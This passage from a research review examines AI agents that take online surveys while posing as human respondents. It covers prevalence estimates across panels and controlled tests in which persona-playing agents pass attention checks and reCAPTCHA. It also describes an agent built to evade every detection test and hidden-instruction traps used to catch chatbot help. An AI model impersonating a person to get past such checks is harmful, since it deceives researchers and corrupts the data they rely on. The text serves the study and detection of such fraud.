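| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 26.7% |
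| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 60.0% |

The last column uses the lowest detection rate that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found for a commercial agent, which was 66.7% of runs when a person helped ChatGPT Atlas through the survey. The researchers suspect that a flaw in the survey design lowered that figure. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* reports that in a statewide Californian survey with more fraudulent records than valid ones, the two best checks combined missed about a quarter of the fraud.

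The correction breaks down when a test flags people as often as machines, because the denominator is then zero. Tests that use only the answers can come close to this. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that answers written from scratch by a model could be detected, as could, to some extent, answers that a model had revised. Detection was near chance for surveys completed by agents. Comparing patterns across each respondent's full set of answers raised the probability of ranking a random machine respondent as more suspicious than a random person from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. That gain is useful for research on detection, but a researcher who used such a test to exclude participants would still make many mistakes.

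Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew all of their tests, and the tests never detected it. If many respondents used agents like that, the flagged share would not include them. The researchers think such widespread use is unlikely because the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Their argument is good at 2026 prices but weaker for better-paid studies or cheaper models.

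Chance also matters with samples this small. The 6.0% on Prolific is 12 people out of 200, and the 2.4% in the room is 5 out of 211. The difference is not statistically significant, and a rough 95% interval for Prolific's corrected share runs from zero to nearly 8%. The 2.4% is probably a little too low as a false-positive rate, since the researchers chose the five tests partly because few of these same 211 people failed them. The conclusion that MTurk did far worse than Prolific still holds.

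### People who fail the tests

The 2.4% comes from people who took the survey with research assistants present. Someone at home can look up the answer to a question that was meant to be too hard, or paste an answer from a web page. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour could have caused some of the online failures. If 6% of honest panel members failed at least one test for such reasons, the corrected share would be zero on Prolific but still about 37% on MTurk.

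Of the 12 flagged respondents on Prolific, three failed the typing test and two more failed the reverse shibboleth. The other seven passed both and failed only when the researchers added the hidden instruction to choose an option. Every commercial agent that ran without human help failed the typing test, so these seven do not look like unattended agents. They may have pasted the page, including the hidden text, into a chatbot and entered its answer themselves. A persuasion researcher would still want to exclude them, but they are evidence of AI-assisted responses, not of AI agents. The typing test alone, which no one tested in person failed, flagged 1.5% of respondents on Prolific and 37% on MTurk.

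*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study in the same journal, claims more than the evidence supports. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) write that the study documents AI agents "already corrupting" the systems through which societies observe themselves. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues call the flagged respondents potential AI and conclude that some platforms currently appear to have a low rate of agents. The commentary's interpretation is plausible for MTurk, but the Prolific results are compatible with there being no agents.

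Researchers have mistaken people for bots before. The psychologist Litman studied low-quality accounts on MTurk between 2018 and 2023 and found that the workers behind them were probably human, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

A test by the survey company Conjointly ran into the same difficulty. *Searching for survey bots* (Gasior, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 200 people in the United States, all of whom had passed the company's usual quality checks. They answered puzzles that are easy for people and hard for language models. One puzzle resembles an optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal, but in the puzzle one line really is longer. Models tend to give the answer they learned for the original illusion, that the lines are equal.

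No single puzzle separates people from machines perfectly, so Gasior combined the results of several using Bayes' theorem, which requires an initial guess about how common bots are. With a guess of 5%, 8 of the 200 respondents were more likely than not to be bots, and with a guess of 25%, 16 were. The suspects tended to finish the three-minute survey about a minute faster than everyone else, which suggests they were hurried people, since agents that work from screenshots are usually slower. Gasior concludes that bots made up no more than 2–3% after excluding these speeders. However, his own counts leave 4 suspects (2%) under the lowest guess and 10 (5%) under the highest, so the estimate depends largely on the initial guess.

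### Prolific's detector

A study by Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, produced much lower figures. Andrew Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents on 10 platforms, using 13 combinations of platform and recruitment method. To detect agents, they ran an automated check of the environment in which each respondent took the survey, supported by six behavioural indicators. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports the results as about 16% of 400 responses on MTurk and under 1% of about 4,800 from the other sources.

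In a pilot, the automated check caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. Gordon told Retraction Watch that this gave the team "a lot of confidence" in the measure. But if the false-positive rate were 2.4%, all 124 people would still pass about 5% of the time (0.976^124), so the pilot can't confidently rule out rates up to about 2.4%. On every platform except MTurk, the team flagged less than half that share of respondents, so judging by the pilot alone, everyone flagged on those platforms could have been a person.

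The live results narrow this range. If the check wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, it would have flagged about that share of each platform's respondents even with no agents present. It flagged 1% or fewer, so its false-positive rate on those platforms was probably no higher than about 1%. If any of those flags were false positives, agents were even rarer than Gordon and colleagues reported.

Missed agents are the more serious concern for their conclusion. If the check caught only half of the agents, a flagged share of 1% could mean a true share of 2%, and if it caught only a tenth, the true share could be 10%. The 125 successes are weaker evidence on this point than they appear, because they came from 25 runs each of five systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent that Prolific built. They provide little evidence of how the check would perform against an agent designed to evade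 it.

In a related objection, Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside Prolific could verify the study's claims, because the company had not made the check available to external researchers. He also pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the result. Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool, two of the authors work for the company, and a third used to advise it. The remaining authors are academics who said the company had not paid them for their contributions. Westwood had declined an invitation to collaborate.

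These ties are a reason for caution, especially since the company uses the result in its own defence. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites the study as evidence that the threat is for now "more hypothetical than empirical". But the company's researchers have also published unflattering results. Gordon and another Prolific employee co-wrote the 2023 study that found language model use in about a third of summaries on Prolific.

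An independent test would be more useful than further argument about motives. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* includes an open invitation to Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. That would give a better idea of the detection rate, but a trial by someone with no stake in either tool would be more convincing. Westwood's own work has a similar problem, since Rothschild and colleagues complain that he withheld his agent's code.

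Gordon reports that the flagged responses in his study showed low consistency, comprehension and honesty. When his team ran three AI chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore probably came from scripted bots, which have been a problem on MTurk for years, or perhaps from people doing poor work. Similarly, the Prolific participants whom Asher and colleagues caught with keystroke records gave unusually inconsistent scale answers, which suggests that many of them got help with the writing but clicked through the ratings themselves without much care.

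CloudResearch reports even fewer agents than Prolific does. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson writes that the company has detected fully autonomous agents trying to complete surveys in less than 0.1% of traffic. He doesn't disclose the method because he fears it would help the people who build them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged 10.8% of respondents on CloudResearch Connect. Robinson counts only agents that the company is confident about, as a share of all traffic, while the 10.8% includes anyone who failed any of five tests.

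Gordon's estimate is easier to reconcile with the Prolific results from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues. His check is designed to detect agents, and the typing test, which caught every unattended commercial agent tested, flagged 1.5% of respondents. Unattended agents of the kinds both teams tested therefore probably made up about 1% or less of Prolific respondents in these studies. Chatbot help with particular answers is probably more common, at least in studies with a lot of writing.

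The results for MTurk are harder to combine because the 11–16% and 41% figures come from different tests and different groups of workers. Gordon's team recruited workers with high approval ratings. Either result makes MTurk a poor choice for measuring persuasion. The platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so the problem mainly affects existing data and researchers who already had accounts.

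### Suspicious response times

Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, looked for bots in response times on a Posner cueing task, in which participants react as fast as they can to a target that appears after a cue about its location. Many researchers had thought such tasks were safe from bots because they depend on human perception and movement.

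The team had data from 39 Prolific participants. They simulated a simple bot that drew its response times at random from a normal distribution, with the mean and spread taken from the real data, and compared each participant with it on three markers:

- People's response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, while the simulated times form a symmetrical bell curve.
- When people are slower on average in one condition of the task, their times in that condition usually vary more. The simulated times show no such relationship.
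- A person's response time usually depends partly on the times just before it, because attention drifts. Each simulated time is independent of the last.

Several participants resembled the simulated bot, but few matched it on every marker. The researchers suggested that bots may vary in sophistication. Almost any mixture of human and unusual results would fit that explanation, so the claim that these participants were bots is difficult to test. The comparison also lacked a group known to be human, which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues later showed is essential for survey tests.

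In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar task that people had completed offline, and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. He warned against suspecting bots on the basis of behavioural measures alone, since reviewers might begin to demand proof that genuine data came from humans. He also argued that developing a bot for a particular task wouldn't be worth the money.

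In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept the main criticism, writing that Chetverikov "convincingly demonstrated" that the markers could not establish that bots were present in their data. They still maintain their wider warning and support it with videos of bots completing three typical behavioural tasks. They created these bots through prompting alone, which weakens Chetverikov's argument about cost. But the videos show only that a bot can complete such a task, and without the markers there is no evidence that one took part in the original experiment.

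## Controlled tests of AI agents taking surveys

In a controlled test, researchers run the AI agents, so they know which answers come from a machine. This shows what an agent can do, but not how often anyone uses one on a real panel. The best-known test comes from Westwood (2025), *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, which argued that researchers could no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

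### Twenty checks and 300 invented people

Westwood had one general-purpose agent answer as 300 invented people. He drew each person's age, gender, race, education, income, state and party at random, using probabilities based on census estimates. The agent ran mainly on o4-mini, an April 2025 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones.

The agent answered 20 attention checks from four published papers as each of 300 invented people. The checks included instructions to choose a particular answer, tests of reading comprehension and reasoning, and requests for a promise to pay attention. The agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Excluding everyone who failed a check would therefore have removed at most 10 of the 300 people.

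The agent also never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. It declined 97.7% of the deliberately difficult "reverse shibboleth" tasks. That figure is weaker evidence than the 99.8% for attention checks, because Westwood had adjusted the agent using reverse shibboleth questions before finalizing its instructions, but had not done so with attention checks.

### Why attention checks fail

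An attention check tests whether the respondent understands and follows a written instruction. Language models can do this because their developers have trained them to, so a correct answer doesn't show that a person gave it.

Westwood's agent read a short scenario about two responses to a disease outbreak and correctly picked the one with the more certain outcome. In a persuasion study, a correct answer to a question about the argument therefore doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent processed it.

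Westwood did not test people alongside his agent, but later researchers did. CloudResearch's *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research* describes a trial with more than 500 surveys completed by agents and more than 500 by people. In the trial, 91.6% of the agents passed all four attention checks, compared with 88.4% of the people. The figures for people are slightly inconsistent, because the company reports that 3.5% passed none of the four checks but that at least 98.6% passed each of three of them. It may have counted people who left early as failing every check. Excluding the people who passed none raises the share of people who passed all four to 91.6%, the same as for agents.

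*Brief Commentary*, an article on detecting agents in online behavioural research, reports an even lower detection rate. Traditional attention checks caught 2.3% of 526 agents the researchers deployed.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that 86% of people and 68% of agent runs passed the attention checks in the pilot test of Prolific's detector. But most of the agents' failures seem to have come from one system, which Prolific built to take surveys without being caught. If all 25 of its runs failed, the other four agents passed 85% of theirs, about the same as people. Gordon describes this custom agent as close to Westwood's, but Westwood's almost never failed an attention check, so one custom agent's results may be a poor guide to another's.

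In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) tested three small models that anyone can download and run on their own computer. They built a working web survey and carried out 600 runs on one machine in about three hours. All three models passed every embedded attention check, including one that asked about images.

These models could not see the images and relied on text in the page's code that described them, so the image check tested reading rather than vision. When Panda and colleagues replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels, the models' accuracy on the image questions fell towards the 50% expected from guessing between two pictures. The team then tried three models that could process screenshots. Only one completed any surveys, but it performed much better without the descriptions than the earlier models had. Removing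 the descriptions would therefore give only temporary protection and would exclude blind participants who rely on them.

| Test | Agent runs | Human respondents | Agents passing | People passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood | 300 | None | At least 96.7% passed all 20 checks | Not tested |
| CloudResearch | Over 500 | Over 500 | 91.6% passed all four | 88.4% |
| *Brief Commentary* | 526 | 1,007 | 97.7% not caught | Not reported |
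| Gordon | 125 | 125 | 68% | 86% |
| Panda and colleagues | 600 | None | 100% | Not tested |

Attention checks can even increase the share of machines in a sample, because they remove careless people and leave most agents in place. If *p* is the share of machine respondents before exclusions, then:

share after exclusions = (*p* × agents' pass rate) / (*p* × agents' pass rate + (1 − *p*) × people's pass rate)

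With CloudResearch's pass rates, removing respondents who failed the checks would raise the share of agents in a sample from 5% to 5.2%. In a more careless sample, where only 70% of people passed and agents did as well as in *Brief Commentary*, the share would rise from 5% to 6.8%. The checks are still worth using to catch careless respondents, but a low failure rate is not evidence that the respondents were human.

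### Coherent answers and high quality scores

Researchers also judge data by whether a respondent's answers are consistent with each other. Lin writes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that online research has relied for two decades on treating careful, coherent answers as good data.

Westwood's agent did well by this standard. The average monthly rent it reported rose from $591 for invented people in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 for those in the highest. Invented people aged 35 to 44 had about two children and spent about four hours a week at their children's sporting events. Those over 65 had about three children but spent no time at such events, because their children had grown up. When asked to name state capitals, the agent scored 95.5% when posing as people with postgraduate degrees and 30% when posing as people who had not finished high school.

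Some of the answers were too uniform or too accurate. None of the invented people under 30 owned a home, although some Americans that age do. The overall score on questions about state capitals was 74.8%, which Westwood considered unrealistically high for a typical person.

The psychological scales show the same mixture of plausible and suspicious results. Researchers usually check whether the items on a scale agree with one another by calculating Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, it is:

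alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A scale with an alpha above about 0.7 conventionally counts as reliable. Westwood's agent had an alpha of 0.99 on Need for Cognition, which measures how much someone enjoys thinking, and 0.70 on a short test of the Big Five personality traits. Its alpha was 0.49 on Need for Chaos, a scale about wanting to see society torn down. The agent never endorsed two of the Need for Chaos items, and Westwood thinks the model's safety guardrails were probably part of the reason.

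The 0.99 deserves as much suspicion as the 0.49. On an 18-item scale, it implies that the items correlate with each other at about 0.9 on average, and a shorter scale would need an even higher correlation. People rarely answer different questions that consistently. But researchers normally look for values that are too low, so they might take 0.99 as a sign of an excellent sample.

Westwood claimed only that the agent's answers were plausible enough to pass existing filters. Without a human sample, he could not show how closely they resembled people's answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* provides part of that comparison by setting machine-generated answers to three real surveys beside genuine human ones. Agents that played a character did not fully reproduce how individual people respond across a whole survey, but no single sign of this was reliable, because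 suitable instructions could remove it.

Gordon and colleagues compared the data quality of agents and people in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which assessed human respondents on seven behavioural dimensions. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the agents did better than people on nearly all measures, while Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, says slightly more cautiously that they scored "at or above average human levels". On either account, researchers cannot conclude from a high quality score that a respondent is human.

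Agents that score well on quality checks can also distort comparisons between panels, because they count as good respondents and make their platform look like better value. Bradley reports that panels recruiting their own members cost $8.26 for each respondent who met a 90% quality threshold, while marketplaces that resell access to other companies' respondents cost $74.43. These prices are informative only if the study's detector had already found nearly all the agents.

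### Passing a survey and surviving in a panel

To save time, Westwood produced most of his agent's answers by having the language model generate a full set of responses for each invented person, without using the software that enters them into a survey page. He did document a complete run in Qualtrics, a widely used survey platform. But the 99.8% figure covers only the content of the agent's answers, not whether a platform would have flagged the way they were entered or the account that submitted them.

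Westwood also reports that his agent could enter data on Qualtrics pages with a reCAPTCHA badge. The badge means that the scoring service was running, but some researchers record the scores without blocking respondents who get low ones. In Gordon's test, people averaged 0.98 on reCAPTCHA and agents averaged 0.69. A cutoff of 0.9 flagged 96% of the agents and 7% of the people.

In both trials, behaviour distinguished people from agents far better than attention checks, which the agents mostly passed. Gordon found that analysing mouse movements caught 94% of agents and wrongly flagged 4% of people. CloudResearch combined many behavioural signals in a statistical model, which caught every agent and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of people. Both companies sell detection tools, and CloudResearch doesn't mention testing its model on surveys that weren't used to fit it, so its perfect score may be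 optimistic.

Rothschild and colleagues object that completing one survey is a much narrower achievement than staying in a managed panel. They call for studies of whether agents can participate repeatedly while a platform monitors them, without leaving detectable anomalies. None of these controlled tests examined this.

Their objection is correct and narrows what can be concluded from Westwood's study. He concedes part of it, noting that an attacker would have to create or acquire accounts and then be sampled by the panel. He also says he does not claim that synthetic respondents dominate panels, which is consistent with the low rates Gordon and colleagues found on every platform except MTurk.

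The objection is weaker when a real panel member lets an agent use an established account, because the platform must then detect a change in behaviour. CloudResearch says it monitors members' behaviour for consistency over time, which could reveal such a change, but its trial tested only single surveys.

According to the data statement in Westwood's manuscript, the code for generating and analysing the responses is public, and he withheld only the scripts that submit answers to Qualtrics, to prevent misuse. This contradicts another claim by Rothschild and colleagues, that he withheld his code and so nobody could independently validate his central claims. With the public code, other researchers can repeat the attention-check test using o4-mini or a newer model. But they can't examine how the agent behaves on a live survey page, which is most relevant to whether it could stay in a panel undetected.

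The critics' ties to Prolific are a reason for some caution, because a company that sells access to participants benefits when researchers believe agents are rare. CloudResearch also sells access to participants, but it promotes its detection software by calling agents an "existential threat". But readers can judge the disagreement about code without considering anyone's motives, because they can check the data statement.

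### Refusals and running costs

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested how commercial browser agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity responded to surveys. The agents' behaviour varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys that were not intended for them. Westwood asked nine models a question that called for different answers from humans and language models. By contrast, seven of them gave the human answer.

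This is probably because Westwood had assigned his models a human character to play. If a worker just gives a commercial agent a survey link, it may refuse or disclose that it is an AI, so a direct question about AI could be an easy way to catch some casual users. It probably wouldn't catch anyone who had set up an agent specifically to pass as a person. Newer models may be better at answering surveys but less likely to impersonate someone, so Westwood's results with o4-mini could understate or overstate the present risk.

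Westwood estimated that completing a typical survey with a commercial model would cost about $0.05 and earn $1.50, a margin of about 97%. The $0.05 covers the model's answers, but not the accounts or the earnings lost when a panel bans an account. In December 2025, CloudResearch judged that human fraud was still more cost-effective than autonomous agents, though it expected that to change. Even a modest profit might be enough for someone who already has an account and only wants to save time.

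### Laboratory subjects as a benchmark

Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared online participants with AI agents and with human subjects in a laboratory. Data quality was high on some platforms but not on others. They also propose that researchers run a first study and invite only the participants who did well in it to the main one.

Laboratory subjects make a better benchmark than ordinary panel members because researchers know the subjects are people. CloudResearch and Gordon both recruited their human comparison groups online. If a few of those recruits used an agent, correctly detecting it would count as a false alarm. A check is useful for detecting agents only if most people pass it and most agents fail, which researchers can test when they know which respondents are people and which are agents.

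The project's website, *data quality hub*, separates three questions that a single quality score can conflate: whether participants pay attention, whether a machine produced the response, and whether one person submitted several responses. Attention checks mainly address the first. Its checks for machines include whether the respondent typed the text by hand and whether Google's reCAPTCHA score was at least 0.5. That cutoff looks lenient, since the agents in Gordon's test averaged 0.69 and many would probably have passed.

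A laboratory is a less useful benchmark for some of the other checks. The website lists tests that try to catch people with several accounts by looking for shared internet addresses and for five or more responses from the same location. People tested in the same room could fail both, even though each took part only once. They may also behave differently from people at home. In a pilot for their survey, Xu and Malkin found that student volunteers tested in person did not browse other sites, although online participants often did.

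## How language models respond to persuasive messages and experimental treatments

When a language model supplies ratings in a persuasion study, the treatment can affect its ratings differently from people's. Machine answers dilute the measured effect if the treatment has almost no effect on the model, and they make the message look more persuasive than it is if the treatment affects the model more than it affects people.

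Take a message that argues for a tax on sugary drinks, and a model that would otherwise rate the tax at 60. It could react in four ways:

- The model never receives the message, because a worker pasted only the rating question. It returns about 60 in both groups, so M is zero.
- The model receives the message but keeps to its persona or an earlier answer. An agent that plays a voter who dislikes taxes, and that has already answered 30, may answer 30 again. M is again close to zero.
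- The argument changes the output. The model returns 70 because the text now contains reasons in favour, and a better argument might have produced 80.
- The model infers that the researcher expects support to rise and answers accordingly. It may return 70 for a weak argument as readily as for a strong one.

Researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether a model is responding to the argument or to the study's apparent purpose. This matters when they compare messages, because a model that responds to arguments may favor different ones than people do, while a model that responds only to the study's purpose would raise the scores of all messages on the same side by a similar amount.

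### Guessing the hypothesis

Westwood had his agent take part in two well-known political science experiments. The agent was the same o4-mini system with invented personas that passed nearly all the attention checks. The first experiment tests whether people are less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. The agent read about either a democracy or a non-democracy, indicated whether it would support an American strike, and then guessed the study's hypothesis. Its guess was correct in 84.7% of trials in one condition and 96.3% in the other.

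| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Support for striking a non-democracy | 57% | 50% |
| Support for striking a democracy | 23% | 41% |
| Gap | 34 points | 9 points |

The human figures come from a replication that Mummolo and Peterson published in 2019. The reported standard errors imply a 95% margin of error of about 7 points for the agent's gap and 3 points for people's, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The agent's gap is larger mostly because its support in the democracy condition was 18 points below people's.

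Part of the difference may come from how the agent used the scale. More than a fifth of people said they neither favoured nor opposed a strike, while the agent almost never gave that answer. Leaving out people's neutral answers widens their gap to roughly 13 points, still far below the agent's 34.

In the second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent gave hypothesis-confirming answers only about 3 points more often than people did. Two experiments with such different results can't establish a typical size for M.

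Westwood interprets the results as a synthetic demand effect, in which the agent infers the hypothesis and produces data that confirm it. The evidence is compatible with this but doesn't establish it, because he asked the agent to guess the hypothesis only after it had answered. A model that treats democracy as a strong reason not to attack would produce the same wide gap without first inferring the hypothesis, and could then guess it easily. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of these experiments, since both are published classics.

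Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied what the prompt revealed about a study. One task was the Asch conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. Human participants go along with the group about 37% of the time. When the prompt described a routine group task, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never did so in 120 trials. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it did so in 83.3% of trials. In those answers, the model stated the correct line and then chose the group's line.

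Only the description of the task changed, so this is cleaner evidence than Westwood's that a model can produce the result a study is known for. But two Llama models stayed at or near zero whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Researchers running a real survey also don't tell respondents the hypothesis. Bose did not test whether subtler clues would have the same effect, and acknowledges that the name may have worked as an instruction to conform.

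Another of Bose's tasks measured anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number just mentioned. The name of the experiment made no difference in this task. The number had no effect on the model's estimates when the question was about a real fact, but determined them almost completely when the question was about an invented quantity. If persuasion works similarly, a message about an obscure local policy would change a model's answers more than a message about a subject that its training data cover at length.

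The purpose of an ordinary persuasion study is easy to infer, because participants read a page of arguments for a policy and then rate that policy. It is still unclear whether language models act on that inference when nobody names the study.

### How easily arguments shift a model's answers

Most experiments on persuading language models use questions with correct answers. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models over three rounds of persuasion on difficult multiple-choice questions. After sustained misleading arguments, even the best model, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases. The first round usually had the largest effect.

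Models differ widely in how much persuasive messages change their answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models on general facts, medical questions and social bias. In the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of the changes came at the first persuasive message. Training against persuasion made GPT-4o-mini resist 98.6% of the time, but did little for the Llama models. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) measured how far models' distributions of answers moved after opposing arguments, with 0 meaning no change. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.04 and Phi-3 about 0.25.

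*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which larger models and those trained to reason step by step were harder to persuade. This suggests that M would be smaller for the models workers are most likely to use now. But these experiments mostly measure whether a model abandons a fact, and models may be easier to persuade on questions of taste or policy, which have no correct answer.

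A model's answer can also change for reasons other than persuasion. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured how often models changed their stance on a controversial claim and kept the new one through eight unrelated exchanges. For a GPT model and a Mistral model, every persuasive tactic increased lasting change. A Llama model changed most often in the control condition, which used no tactic, so without that condition its instability would have looked like persuasion.

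Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, test something closer to attitude change. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite replies and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies from 2,262 posts, each pair containing one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged in that role whether each reply changed their view.

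The models agreed only slightly with the original posters. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had persuaded people, kappa equals the difference between a model's acceptance rates for successful and unsuccessful replies, which was between 8 and 18 percentage points.

The published error rates show how much overall susceptibility varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84% of the replies that had persuaded people and 75% of those that hadn't, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. If Gemini's answers contaminated a study, almost any message would look effective. GLM's answers would inflate the apparent effect much less, but neither model's answers would help much in identifying the better message.

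The low agreement is partly due to the benchmark. Each human verdict comes from a single poster, who may have ignored a good argument or rewarded a bad one, and other people would disagree with some of those verdicts. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so answers from a mixture of chatbots would tend to share errors rather than cancel them out.

Chen and colleagues also found that the longer the original post, the less likely the models were to report a change, an association more than three times as strong as in people. The researchers didn't vary post length experimentally, but a detailed persona or a long record of earlier answers might likewise make a model hold more firmly to its assigned position and so reduce M. Westwood's agent kept a memory of its earlier answers, but it gave its view on the strike only once, so that experiment can't show whether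 a first rating would have kept a second one close to it.

### Simulated effects compared with measured ones

In another group of experiments, researchers test whether models can stand in for people. They give a model the materials from a real experiment, collect simulated answers for each condition, and compare the treatment effect with the one found in people. They do this to save money, but the comparison also shows what an AI agent would have contributed as a respondent in the original study.

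The largest study is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026). Its archive holds 70 survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The effects simulated with GPT-4 correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that nobody had published or posted before the model's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), reports a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects.

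The simulations also systematically overestimated the effects. The correlation can still be high because it depends on whether larger real effects go with larger simulated ones, not on whether their sizes match. If every simulated effect were exactly three times the real one, the correlation would be perfect. For contamination, the overestimation and the correlation together mean that M tends to be larger than H, often in the same direction.

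Other studies find the same tendency less consistently. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites replications by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects. The reproduced effects were often larger than the originals, and GPT-4 sometimes showed effects where people had shown none. In Hoq and Weninger's own experiment, 522 Prolific workers rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI-generated credibility label. The researchers then gave three models each participant's profile, the same headlines and any labels the participant had seen.

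| Respondents | Share of variation in ratings due to seeing labels |
|---|---|
| People | About 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | About 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | About 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 16.8% |

The measure is partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. It depends on the spread of the ratings as well as the size of the shift, so equal values don't guarantee equal shifts. But a second comparison supports the ordering. Hoq and Weninger calculated the shift for each of 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. GPT-5.2's shifts correlated with people's at 0.86 and were the closest to them in size. A strong model given a simple cue can therefore have an M close to H, while a very small model reacts far more than people do.

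Climate messages were harder to simulate. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 messages or exercises. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each participant's profile and the message that person had received. The language models simulated individual answers about as accurately as ordinary regression models did, but their estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

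Those errors include noise in the human data. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each combination contained only about 80 people on average, so the measured effects were uncertain by several points and even a perfect simulation would not have matched them exactly. The models add substantial error beyond this noise. This weakens the case for testing agents only on their individual answers, because an agent can give a realistic rating in each condition and still get the difference between conditions wrong.

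Li and Ji edited three of the messages to see what the models were responding to. When they reversed the persuasive force of a message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of its effect on climate beliefs fell by 4.5 points. Doing the same to a message about changing social norms reduced the overestimate by 2.4 points. Estimates of attitudes generally followed the direction of the argument, though milder edits sometimes reduced them by a similar amount. Estimates of what people would do in a task that got trees planted changed in no consistent direction.

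This suggests that ratings of attitude are more open to machine persuasion than measures of behaviour. But it doesn't show whether the responses reflect the argument or the study's apparent purpose, because reversing an argument also reverses the result that a reader would expect the researcher to want.

The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. When it asked the models to infer a participant's values before answering, the average error in the treatment effects fell to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. When it supplied answers from similar participants instead, the error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points in Claude 3 Haiku, even though the individual answers became more realistic. M therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so two agents running the same model could have very different treatment effects if their owners wrote different prompts.

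Larger models do somewhat better. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model reproduced seven of nine experiments on business operations, while the 7-billion-parameter version failed on six. Newer models, however, do not necessarily behave more like people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had 47 models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey using the profiles of 100 real employees. In five of ten product lines, the newest release resembled the human sample less closely than an earlier one did, and no newest release was clearly better. Their survey contained no treatment, so it provides no direct evidence about M, but the results are a reason not to assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

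### What persuades people and what persuades models

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because people and models responded to the same replies. They calculated an odds ratio for each feature of a reply, holding the other features constant. A ratio above 1 means the feature made success more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made success less likely.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
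|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Lists or similar formatting | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Inclusive words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

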